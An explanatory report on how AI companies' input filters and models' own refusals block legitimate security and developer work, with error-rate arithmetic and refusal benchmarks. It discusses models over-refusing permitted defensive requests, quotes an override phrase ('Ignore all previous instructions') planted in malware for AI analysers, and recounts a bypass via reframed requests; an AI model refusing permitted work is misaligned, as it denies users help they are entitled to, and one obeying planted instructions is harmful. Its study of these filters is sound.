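# The cost of AI input filters for developers and security professionals

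## What are input filters, and why does security work set them off?

An input filter is any automated check that can stop, divert or weaken an AI model's answer because of what a request contains. AI companies use these filters to guard against users who want help with a cyberattack and against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that somebody else's AI system will follow them. Software developers and security professionals work with the same commands, code and files as attackers, so the filters stop some of their requests too.

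Suppose a security analyst at a hospital finds an unfamiliar script, a few hundred lines of deliberately scrambled JavaScript, on a receptionist's computer. The analyst pastes it into a chatbot and asks what it does and how it survives a restart. With a good answer, the hospital knows what to delete and which other machines to check. But a criminal who bought the script and can't get it to work could paste the same lines and ask the same question.

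Security people call this kind of help dual use, meaning that it serves both defence and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone about to fix the code or from someone looking for a way in. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists analysing malware (hostile software) among the benign uses that its filters should leave alone. But in *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, Anthropic warns that its safety classifiers may interrupt this work.

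### How a request gets stopped

The model itself may refuse the analyst's request. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and OpenAI gives stealing login details as an example of what its models should refuse. The refusal appears as ordinary text in the conversation, so the analyst can reply, explain the situation and perhaps get further. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained that model with an additional, stricter boundary that rules out most dual-use help, and it applies a stricter boundary to accounts it judges to be higher risk. The hospital's question could therefore be answered on one account and refused on another.

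Misuse classifiers work outside the model. Anthropic describes its safety classifiers as smaller, automated AI systems that detect dangerous requests and harmful outputs. They have to be fast because they check an enormous volume of text. OpenAI uses two stages. A quick classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry. If it does, a slower model matches the response against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The analyst's script is about cybersecurity, so it would almost certainly, and correctly, set off the quick classifier. Whether the response is blocked would then depend on the slower model. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns of activity inside the main model as it generates text, and holds back the text while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, so an answer can start normally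 and stop partway through.

*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that Anthropic's classifiers review files, web search results and stored memory as well as the typed message, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. Classifiers don't always block a request, however. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that when a classifier suspects spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that tells the model how to behave. The user still gets an answer, but a more guarded one.

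It can be hard to tell whether the model declined a request or a classifier blocked it. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows that a program calling the model gets the label "refusal" in both cases. A separate field can name the classifier, but that field is sometimes empty. People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, may get a more explicit message. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking it for interesting patterns in some new settings for git hooks and getting an error message about "violative cyber content". Git hooks are small scripts that the version-control program git runs automatically. They are a routine part of programming, but the block was not random, because a script that runs by itself is an obvious place for an intruder to hide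 commands.

Some systems send a blocked request to a less capable model. On Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic sends flagged requests about offensive security techniques to the older Claude Opus 4.8, shows a notice, and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the older model until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can set off the same classifier again. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, which may block the request too. As Anthropic points out, the older model should be good enough for many legitimate questions. Users lose the most when the task is hard enough to need the newer model.

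Flags also accumulate across requests. OpenAI tells users that a high volume of potentially risky requests can bring extra checks on everything they send for a time, including requests unrelated to security. It adds that a warning notice does not by itself mean the user broke the rules. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that companies building products on its models can temporarily lose access after enough suspicious activity. If a company has not given each of its users a separate identifier, the suspension may cover the whole organisation. In severe cases, OpenAI may ban an account. OpenAI itself calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in this field, and it might catch a malware analyst who asks forty alarming but legitimate questions a day.

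### Guarding the world, guarding the user

Misuse filters (the trained refusals and the misuse classifiers) are meant to stop users from harming others. An injection detector protects the user from text that other people wrote. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes prompt injection as someone smuggling instructions to an AI agent inside content that the agent takes in from elsewhere. (An agent is a model that acts as well as answers, for instance by opening files and running commands.) For example, a detector might catch a hidden line on a web page that tells the agent to send the user's passwords to a stranger.

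Products differ in where the detector runs and what it does when it finds something. Anthropic runs one in the "auto mode" of its programming assistant. It scans files, web pages and command output before they reach the agent, and if something looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, it adds a warning to treat the text as suspect. Microsoft offers a detector called Prompt Shields to companies that build on AI models, and lets them choose whether to block the text or only record the finding.

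The two jobs also overlap a little in Microsoft's product. It covers "document attacks", where the attacker is a third party, and "user prompt attacks", where the user tries to talk the model out of its own rules. The check for user prompt attacks uses the technique of an injection detector but serves the purpose of a misuse filter, because the suspect is the user. Some of the signs it looks for are common in programming. Microsoft's list of attack types includes encoded text and ciphers, and one of its sample attacks is a user who wants to talk only in URL encoding, the format that web addresses use for special characters.

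Technical users run into both kinds of filter because they work with hostile text. Someone who builds a chatbot keeps a file of injection attempts to test it with, and someone who investigates a break-in reads the intruder's commands. Malware authors have also begun to include text meant for AI models. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample that contained the words "Ignore all previous instructions", aimed at any AI model that might examine it. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) reports that at least one spyware developer put a long comment at the top of the program, with fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. A computer skips comments when it runs a program, so the spyware still works, but an AI model that examines the file processes the comment first.

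If the hospital's script had carried such a header, the fake instructions could have set off an injection detector and the weapons text a misuse classifier before anyone reached the code that mattered. A detector that only adds a warning would let the analyst carry on, but one that blocks would withhold the file the analyst needs to understand. Microsoft suggests that customers who get too many false alarms could exempt trusted sources from scanning. That is sensible for an office summarising its own memos, but it doesn't help a malware analyst, whose sources are untrustworthy by definition.

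### Who gets caught

The people affected have little in common except that their work resembles an attack. Some are paid to break into systems with permission, while others don't think of their work as security work.

| Who | An ordinary task | What an attacker could want from the same request |
|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Ask whether a login form passes typed text straight to the database | A way past the login |
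| System administrator | Write a script that lists every machine on the office network and the services it offers | A map of targets |
| Penetration tester, who attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses | Turn an ordinary account on a client's server into an administrator's | Full control of a hacked server |
| Malware analyst | Unscramble a malicious script and explain how it hides | Ideas for a script that hides better |
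| Incident responder, who investigates and repairs break-ins | Work out from the logs how an intruder moved between machines | A route to use again |
| Bug bounty hunter, who reports flaws to companies for a reward | Build a small demonstration that a flaw is real | A working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) |
| Student | Crack a password in a practice exercise | Somebody's password |

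Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists exploit generation, penetration testing and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities as requests that may fall back to an older model. Scanning readable source code remains open to everyone. Anthropic therefore intends the filter to stop the penetration tester in the table, but when it stops the developer, that is more likely to be a mistake.

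### Counting the mistakes

A filter can be wrong in two ways, and the standard vocabulary for them comes from a table with four cells.

| | The filter stops or diverts the request | The filter lets the request through |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate request** | False positive | True negative |
| **Harmful request** | True positive | False negative |

The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the filter stops or diverts:

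false positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)

The false positive rate is easy to misread because its formula leaves out harmful requests. When those are rare, most of a filter's blocks can be mistakes even if the rate is low. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, 10 are harmful. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would block about 100 of the 9,990 legitimate requests. If it also caught 9 of the 10 harmful ones, more than nine in ten of its roughly 109 blocks would be mistakes.

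The error rate also depends on whose requests are counted. Suppose that only 200 of the legitimate requests were about security, and that all 100 mistakes were among them. The rate would be 1% for users as a whole and 50% for people doing security work. OpenAI expects its cybersecurity checks to affect only a small portion of traffic. That may well be true, but a penetration tester could learn almost nothing from it about how often the checks would affect their own work.

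A stricter filter usually produces fewer false negatives but more false positives. For that reason, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. People can also disagree about which row a request belongs in. A penetration test that the client has agreed to is legitimate work, so blocking it is a false positive under the definition above. But Anthropic intends to block such requests on Fable 5 until it can better limit them to people it knows are acting properly. The company would therefore consider the block correct, and a count of classifier errors would leave it out.

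### Permission is not in the text

According to Anthropic, the difference between a legitimate attack and a criminal one is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The request usually doesn't contain the answer. A penetration tester's authority comes from a signed agreement that names the systems and the dates, a bug bounty hunter's from rules the company has published, and a developer's from owning the code. The same command to scan a client's server is a paid service on the last day of the contract and may be a crime the next day.

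Users can explain why they are asking, but an attacker can type the same explanation or paste in a forged contract, and a filter cannot check with the client. OpenAI advises people whose requests it has blocked to narrow the request, focus on the defensive purpose and leave out unnecessary detail about the exploit. This advice probably helps honest users, but dishonest users can follow it too, and OpenAI cautions that new wording does not change whether a request is allowed.

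The text of a request can still be good evidence of intent, as when someone names a bank's live servers and asks how to wipe the logs afterwards. Companies also look beyond the single message. Anthropic is incorporating signs of an account's trustworthiness into its safeguards on Opus 5, and OpenAI uses a wider context when it monitors users it considers high risk. These signals describe a person's record, but neither they nor an identity check can show whether a particular client agreed to a particular test. OpenAI tells the security professionals it has approved that their access does not set the scope of an engagement, and that in automated work they should check each sensitive action against the approved scope before it runs.

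## How do AI companies decide what to block?

A company can rarely tell from a request's text whether the sender has permission, so it has to decide how suspicious a request must look before blocking it. A classifier gives each request a score, usually between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the text resembles the harmful examples in the classifier's training data. The company sets a threshold, and the filter blocks any request that scores above it.

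One type of classifier, the linear probe, is simple enough to write out in full. While the main model processes text, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the activations, the w's are weights learned in training, b is a constant and σ is the squeezing function. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. During training they averaged the totals over neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words), because otherwise one token with an unusually high total could flag a whole harmless text. Averaging should help a developer who mentions a hacking tool once, but it probably helps less for an incident responder whose log file mentions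 the tool on every other line.

### What a stricter threshold costs

Suppose that 1,000,000 requests reach a filter and 100 of them are malicious. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It stops 99 attacks and about 5,000 harmless requests, so 98% of its blocks are mistakes. The company could also set the same filter looser or stricter:

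| Threshold | Attacks stopped | Attacks missed | Harmless requests stopped | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 90 | 10 | about 1,000 | 92% |
| As above | 99 | 1 | about 5,000 | 98% |
| Stricter | 100 | 0 | about 20,000 | 99.5% |

Moving from the looser setting to the middle one blocks nine more attacks, but also 4,000 more harmless requests, or about 440 for each attack. Blocking the last attack means blocking another 15,000 harmless requests. Real filters tend to follow the same pattern, because the attacks that still get through look the most like ordinary work.

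In principle, a company could calculate where to stop. Call the harm from a missed attack H and the cost of a mistaken block C, and suppose that the score is an accurate estimate, p, of the chance that a request is malicious. Blocking is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost it can be expected to impose:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + H)

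If a missed attack is 10,000 times as bad as a mistaken block, the filter should stop any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious. Nearly every request that scores close to that threshold will be harmless, so a high share of mistaken blocks doesn't show that the company chose badly. But the harm of a missed attack includes only the extra harm that the answer makes possible. If the attacker could get the same answer from another model, that harm is close to zero, however alarming the request looks.

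Nobody has good figures for H or C, and engineers often start from how many blocks they are willing to accept. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then paid people to try to break through, to measure how much security the classifiers provided at that refusal rate.

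### Anthropic's four categories

A threshold is useful only if the right requests score high. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; programs that wipe disks; hiding from antivirus software; tampering with logs; writing, improving or debugging malware | Block all of it |
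| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; bug bounties; writing exploits; gaining administrator rights; moving from one hacked machine to the next; security assessments of industrial control systems | Block it for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; research on the dark web; testing encryption protocols; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block "a large fraction" |
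| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; installing patches; configuring firewalls; log analysis; incident response; malware reverse engineering (working out what a hostile program does); studying for certificates | Allow it, and treat any block as a probable false positive |

Anthropic classifies a task by how much more it helps attackers than defenders. This test disadvantages penetration testers and bug bounty hunters, because their work consists of doing what an intruder would do. Log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering count as benign. Anthropic concedes that defenders also regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as hiding from security software. It prohibits them anyway because real attackers use them so often and the potential harm is high.

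One person's related tasks can fall into different categories. When the hospital analyst asks what the scrambled script does, that is reverse engineering, which counts as benign. But malware analysts also run samples on an isolated machine to see what they connect to. If the script crashes there and the analyst asks why, the question looks a lot like malware debugging, which Anthropic prohibits. An incident responder who reads the logs to trace an intruder's path is also doing benign work, but repeating the intruder's jump between two machines to check that the repair holds would probably count as high-risk.

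Anthropic regards finding software flaws as good for defenders on the whole, so on Fable 5 it aimed to block only "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. The rule follows the reasoning about H above, but it is hard to build into a classifier because a request's risk depends on what competing models can do that month and on how obscure the flaw is, which nobody knows before the search.

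Anthropic adds a safety margin on top of the categories by setting the threshold so low that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin covers much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are unusual ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. If a user gets only slightly past the filter, the request is still within the margin, so the answer is probably harmless.

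### The launch, withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of trusted defenders Mythos 5, the same underlying model with looser filters. Anthropic said at the time that it had made Fable's safeguards stricter than ideal to release the model "both safely and quickly". The filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and did not find one. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

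Three days after the launch, the US government put both models under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off the models, inside and outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

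Anthropic then ran the report's cases on other models. Several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released long before Fable. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached a borderline task inside the safety margin, and that the task was routine defensive work.

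The company ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but Moussouris, an outside expert who said Anthropic was not paying her, took much the same view. Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which she describes the testers as IT experts asking for help to find and patch bugs. Fable refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems, then helped when the testers presented the job as ordinary repair. Moussouris called this "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence.

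Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards found both extraordinarily strong. The company also acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

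By Anthropic's own account, the change prevented little harm, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere, and it made the filter worse for ordinary developers. It may still have been a sensible way to get the model back online. A single publicised bypass had coincided with nearly three weeks offline, while thousands of mistaken blocks had brought only complaints. A company in that position has good reason to block more requests than the harm to the public alone would justify.

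### OpenAI's limits on users and organisations

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI grades how dangerous each model's abilities could be and adds extra filters when the grade is high enough. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) announced the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. "High" means that a model could remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to pass all three of the company's warning tests.

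GPT-5.3-Codex was not far ahead of its predecessor on two of those tests. It matched the older model on a set of professional hacking puzzles and scored 90% against 87% on a test of attacking web applications. A grade has to change at some point, but someone doing the same security work on a slightly better model can suddenly face filters that the previous model didn't have.

On the later GPT-5.6, a suspicious request triggers an additional check, which may delay the answer or replace it with a notice that the content can't be shown. In some cases, OpenAI lets the user reroute the request to GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that does not use the check. OpenAI says this control will not switch models silently. Fable normally switches to a weaker model automatically, so its users get an answer sooner but have to notice that the weaker model wrote it.

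After a run of flagged requests, OpenAI applies extra checks on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the more capable versions. It gives no fixed end date for these checks because new flags extend them. OpenAI also planned for activity in Codex, its programming agent, to affect the same person's requests in ChatGPT, and vice versa. Users can report a mistaken block with the thumbs-down button, which may improve the system later but doesn't lift the checks.

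Programs that call OpenAI's models directly receive an error labelled "cyber_policy" once suspicious activity passes a set threshold. OpenAI also blocks individual requests from customers whose data it does not retain, and the error can arrive after part of the answer has appeared. OpenAI describes a seven-day period of limited access and tells customers to contact support if they need full access sooner. It cuts off a single identified user only after human review and warnings. If a company has not given its users separate identifiers, three penetration testers among the 2,000 customers of a coding tool could cause the other 1,997 to lose access.

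Thresholds on accumulated activity disproportionately affect people who do a lot of security work, even when the filter is just as accurate for them. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of legitimate security questions, a developer who asks ten a week would average one flag every five weeks. An analyst whose automated agent sends 1,000 a week would average twenty flags a week, and would reach almost any account limit long before the developer. OpenAI says it is still calibrating these systems and that they may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work.

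### Better classifiers and different rules

Adjusting the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A more accurate classifier can reduce both, and Anthropic's work on weapons-related requests is the best evidence of this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a test on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The system used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. Attackers exploited this separation, in one case by scattering fragments of a harmful question across a block of computer code. Such attacks may be part of the reason that filters now check ordinary-looking code closely.

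Cunningham and colleagues replaced the request classifier with one that reads the request and answer together. In tests with human attackers, this roughly halved the rate of serious successes, from about 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, but the system needed about 50% more computing power. To reduce this, they added a small classifier that checked all traffic first and passed about 10% of it to the large one. The small classifier could flag more harmless traffic because a flag led to a check by the large classifier instead of a refusal. The rate of serious successes stayed the same, and the computing power needed fell to less than a fifth of its previous level.

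The final version used a linear probe for the initial screening. When Cunningham and colleagues ran it in the background on live traffic, it flagged 0.05%, down from 0.38% for the early system. It was also the hardest to break of the systems they tested. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

The experiment covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its figures may not apply to cybersecurity, where millions of programmers handle passwords, network scans and crashing programs at work but few people ask about nerve agents. Anthropic used the same design for cybersecurity. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity to a separate trained model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained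 that model on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks run by agents, since these make large-scale abuse possible.

Companies can also change the rules that a classifier learns. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, arguing that it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. In August 2026 it replaced the biology classifier. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. They consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests.

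The drop in blocks mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and doctors and nurses with clinical ones. It helped professional biologists much less. Anthropic still wanted to block questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so those were still sent to a weaker model. A large drop in blocks can therefore make little difference to the profession most affected by them.

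Anthropic made a similar change in cybersecurity a month later. With Fable 5.1, it began to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Penetration testing and exploit writing stayed blocked. Anthropic also kept the block on searching compiled programs, the machine-readable files that software companies ship, because attackers often have only those to work from. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes cyber interventions as a major criticism of the company from developers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised users of Claude Code an average of about 60% fewer of these interventions per session. Part of that reduction comes from the new rule on source code, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

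To check for false positives, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity conversations from two older models and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5's, but more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's looser filter also missed some of the harmful requests to search compiled programs. Anthropic says it made Fable 5.1's filter stricter than those two models' filters to leave a wider safety margin, because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

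### How often the filters fire

Anthropic's published figures use several different units.

| Date | Filter | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Early weapons classifiers, in *Constitutional Classifiers* | 0.38 percentage points more refusals in 5,000 conversations |
| January 2026 | Later weapons classifiers, tested by Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% of live traffic |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 at launch, all subjects, from Anthropic | Less than 5% of sessions |
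| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, cybersecurity only, from Anthropic | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards |

The 0.05% and 5% figures might not be far apart, because a small chance of a stop in each exchange adds up over a session. If a filter stops 0.05% of single exchanges at random, the chance of at least one stop in a session of 100 exchanges is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Programming sessions with an agent can easily run that long. In practice, stops aren't random. They cluster among people who do security work, which an average over all users doesn't show.

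Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and organisations that want looser filters can apply for its twin, Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that early testing recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If the cybersecurity reductions of September and November measured the same thing, only about 16% of the earlier blocks would remain (0.4 × 0.4). But the September figure covers sessions in Claude Code, while the November one comes from early testing across three products, so 16% is at best a rough guide. It also can't be converted into a block rate, because the launch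 figure of less than 5% combined cybersecurity with biology and everything else.

A coding benchmark shows more directly how much the filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports a score of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, which use the same underlying model. Anthropic ran Fable with its normal safeguards on and let Opus 4.8 finish the cybersecurity tasks they flagged, which it says probably lowered Fable's scores. Some of the gap may be chance, but the filters are the obvious explanation for most of it.

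## How often do models refuse legitimate security requests in tests?

The companies' averages don't show how often security requests go unanswered, so outside researchers have sent models security requests that they consider legitimate and counted how many get no answer. The share ranges from under 1% to 100%. The models differ, but much of the range comes from what the researchers asked for. Models answer nearly all general questions about security but often refuse to work on an actual program or server.

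### Counting wrongful refusals

A model can pass a test made up of harmful requests by refusing everything, so testers need harmless requests too. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests from Meta, introduced the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model itself refuses. It measures this with borderline cybersecurity prompts, which sound malicious but aren't. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, while CodeLlama-70B, a model built for programming, refused 70%. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that many models could help with borderline requests and still refuse most requests for help with real attacks. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious prompts, notes that later tests adopted this way of weighing safety against usefulness.

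Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to generate the prompts for *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write harmful prompts and rewrite each one as five harmless prompts that a cautious model might still refuse. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories, such as violence, privacy and illegal activity. None of the categories is cybersecurity, although some prompts resemble security requests, including one that asks for help with "accessing restricted data in a legal and authorized manner".

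For a harder test, Cui and colleagues picked out about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44% and GPT-4o 7%. Those rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts that models tend to refuse. They also found that models that refused harmful prompts more often tended to refuse harmless ones more often too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean that the two rankings were identical).

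*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) presents 500 expert-written prompts on national security and public safety. According to Steel.dev's *Specialized agent benchmark*, each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart, and the subjects are weapons, political violence and crime. Scale Labs' *FORTRESS* page lists separate scores for risk and over-refusal, both out of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, while OpenAI's o1 scored 22 and 5.2. DeepSeek-R1 almost never refused a harmless prompt (0.06) but scored 78 for risk. The trade-off that Cui and colleagues found is therefore real but varies between models, since o1 was nearly as safe as Claude with about a quarter of the wrongful refusals.

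When researchers designed these tests, most refusals came from the model itself. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent the hard OR-Bench prompts to newer models and counted blocks separately from the models' own refusals. Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the prompts, and Anthropic's classifier blocked another 17.4%. A tester who looked only at what the model wrote would have missed nearly three-quarters of the failures.

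### Students defending a network

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend working computer systems while professionals attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students typed during the event. The researchers, who work at Scale AI, used three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

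The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusal rates varied even more by task. Models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis.

Campbell and colleagues count every refusal as a mistake because the competition permitted what the students were doing, though the models had no way to confirm this. Llama refused one student who asked for a tool that would scan every web app on a network and try default passwords every five seconds, to train "our cyber athletes". The request is dual use, and some companies would defend the refusal.

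The way the researchers detected refusals is a bigger problem. Their software counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm unable to", but also if it contained "potentially malicious" or "could be used for". If a student asks about a strange script and the model correctly replies that the script contacts a potentially malicious server, the software records a refusal. This probably inflates the refusal rate for malware analysis more than for any other task.

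Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The software had flagged 50% of them as refusals, the researchers flagged 35%, and the two agreed on 80%. This implies that 35 of the 100 answers the software flagged were not refusals, and that it missed 5 refusals among the other 100. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but that doesn't follow for the overall rate. The software flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so flagged answers were overrepresented in the sample. If the same error rates held across all 2,390 conversations, about 189 of the 291 counted refusals would be real and the software would have missed about 105 more, for a total of 294. The 12.2% may therefore be about right, even though about a third of the answers counted as refusals probably weren't.

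Jordan found similar errors when refusals were counted in newer models. A search for typical refusal phrases counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers as refusals, but two AI judges that read the answers agreed that only 20.9% were, because the model often apologised first and then helped. For Opus 5, the search found 7.0% and the judges found 11.5%, because the model tended to decline in chatty language that the search missed.

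The rates by task are the weakest part of the study. Its appendix lists the search terms that sorted prompts into tasks, but not how many prompts each task contained, so the 43.8% rate for system hardening could come from 7 refusals in 16 prompts or 70 in 160. The sorting was also crude. One search term for firewall work is "pf", the name of a firewall program, which as printed also matches the word "helpful".

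The ranking of the models is more believable. Claude may have received harder requests than Llama, since the total was 2,390 conversations rather than three times that number, which suggests that each request went to only one model. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused far more than GPT-4o on OR-Bench, where both models saw the same prompts.

### Attack words and attack topics

To find out what triggered the refusals, Campbell and colleagues then listed eleven words that attackers use, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained one of these words and 11.2% of the rest. The researchers describe the two groups as semantically equivalent, but they didn't pair up matching prompts. A student who writes "payload" is usually asking about a payload, so the two groups differ in topic as well as wording.

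For the two rates to combine to 12.2%, only about 5% of the prompts, or roughly 120, can have contained an attack word. About 36 of the 291 refusals came from those prompts, and the other 255 or so came from prompts with no word on the list.

The researchers trained simple programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and gave each program different information. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

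| What the program could see | AUC |
|---|---|
| The prompt's embedding | 0.827 |
| Which model answered | 0.623 |
| Attack words and statements of permission | 0.572 |
| The type of task | 0.569 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "How does this program survive a restart?" and "Explain this persistence mechanism" share no important words but would have similar embeddings. A program that uses embeddings can detect that models tend to refuse questions close to these in meaning. Refused prompts clustered together. Among the ten prompts nearest to a refused one, models had refused 32.7% on average, compared with 12.3% among the ten nearest to an answered one.

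An attack word nearly triples the refusal rate of requests that contain it, but only one refused request in eight contains one. A keyword program would therefore miss the other seven, and avoiding the word "exploit" would have helped few of these students.

Campbell and colleagues take the embedding result as evidence that models react to how closely a request resembles harmful material. That seems likely, and companies train misuse classifiers to do the same. But embeddings capture vocabulary as well as meaning, including suspicious words that aren't on the list of eleven. The software also counted phrases like "potentially malicious" as refusals, so the program may partly have learned which questions lead to answers that mention malware.

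### Questions about security mostly get answers

The three competition models are now old, and none had the cybersecurity filters that Anthropic and OpenAI have since added. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes an unnamed tester's June 2026 test of the filters on Claude Fable 5. The tester used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions for AI models, and asked only for the letter of the right answer. The filters blocked 43 of the questions on Fable 5, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

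| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about giraffes and natural selection. Blocking it was absurd, but that was largely Anthropic's policy at launch. The company replaced its biology filter in August, so the biology rows are out of date.

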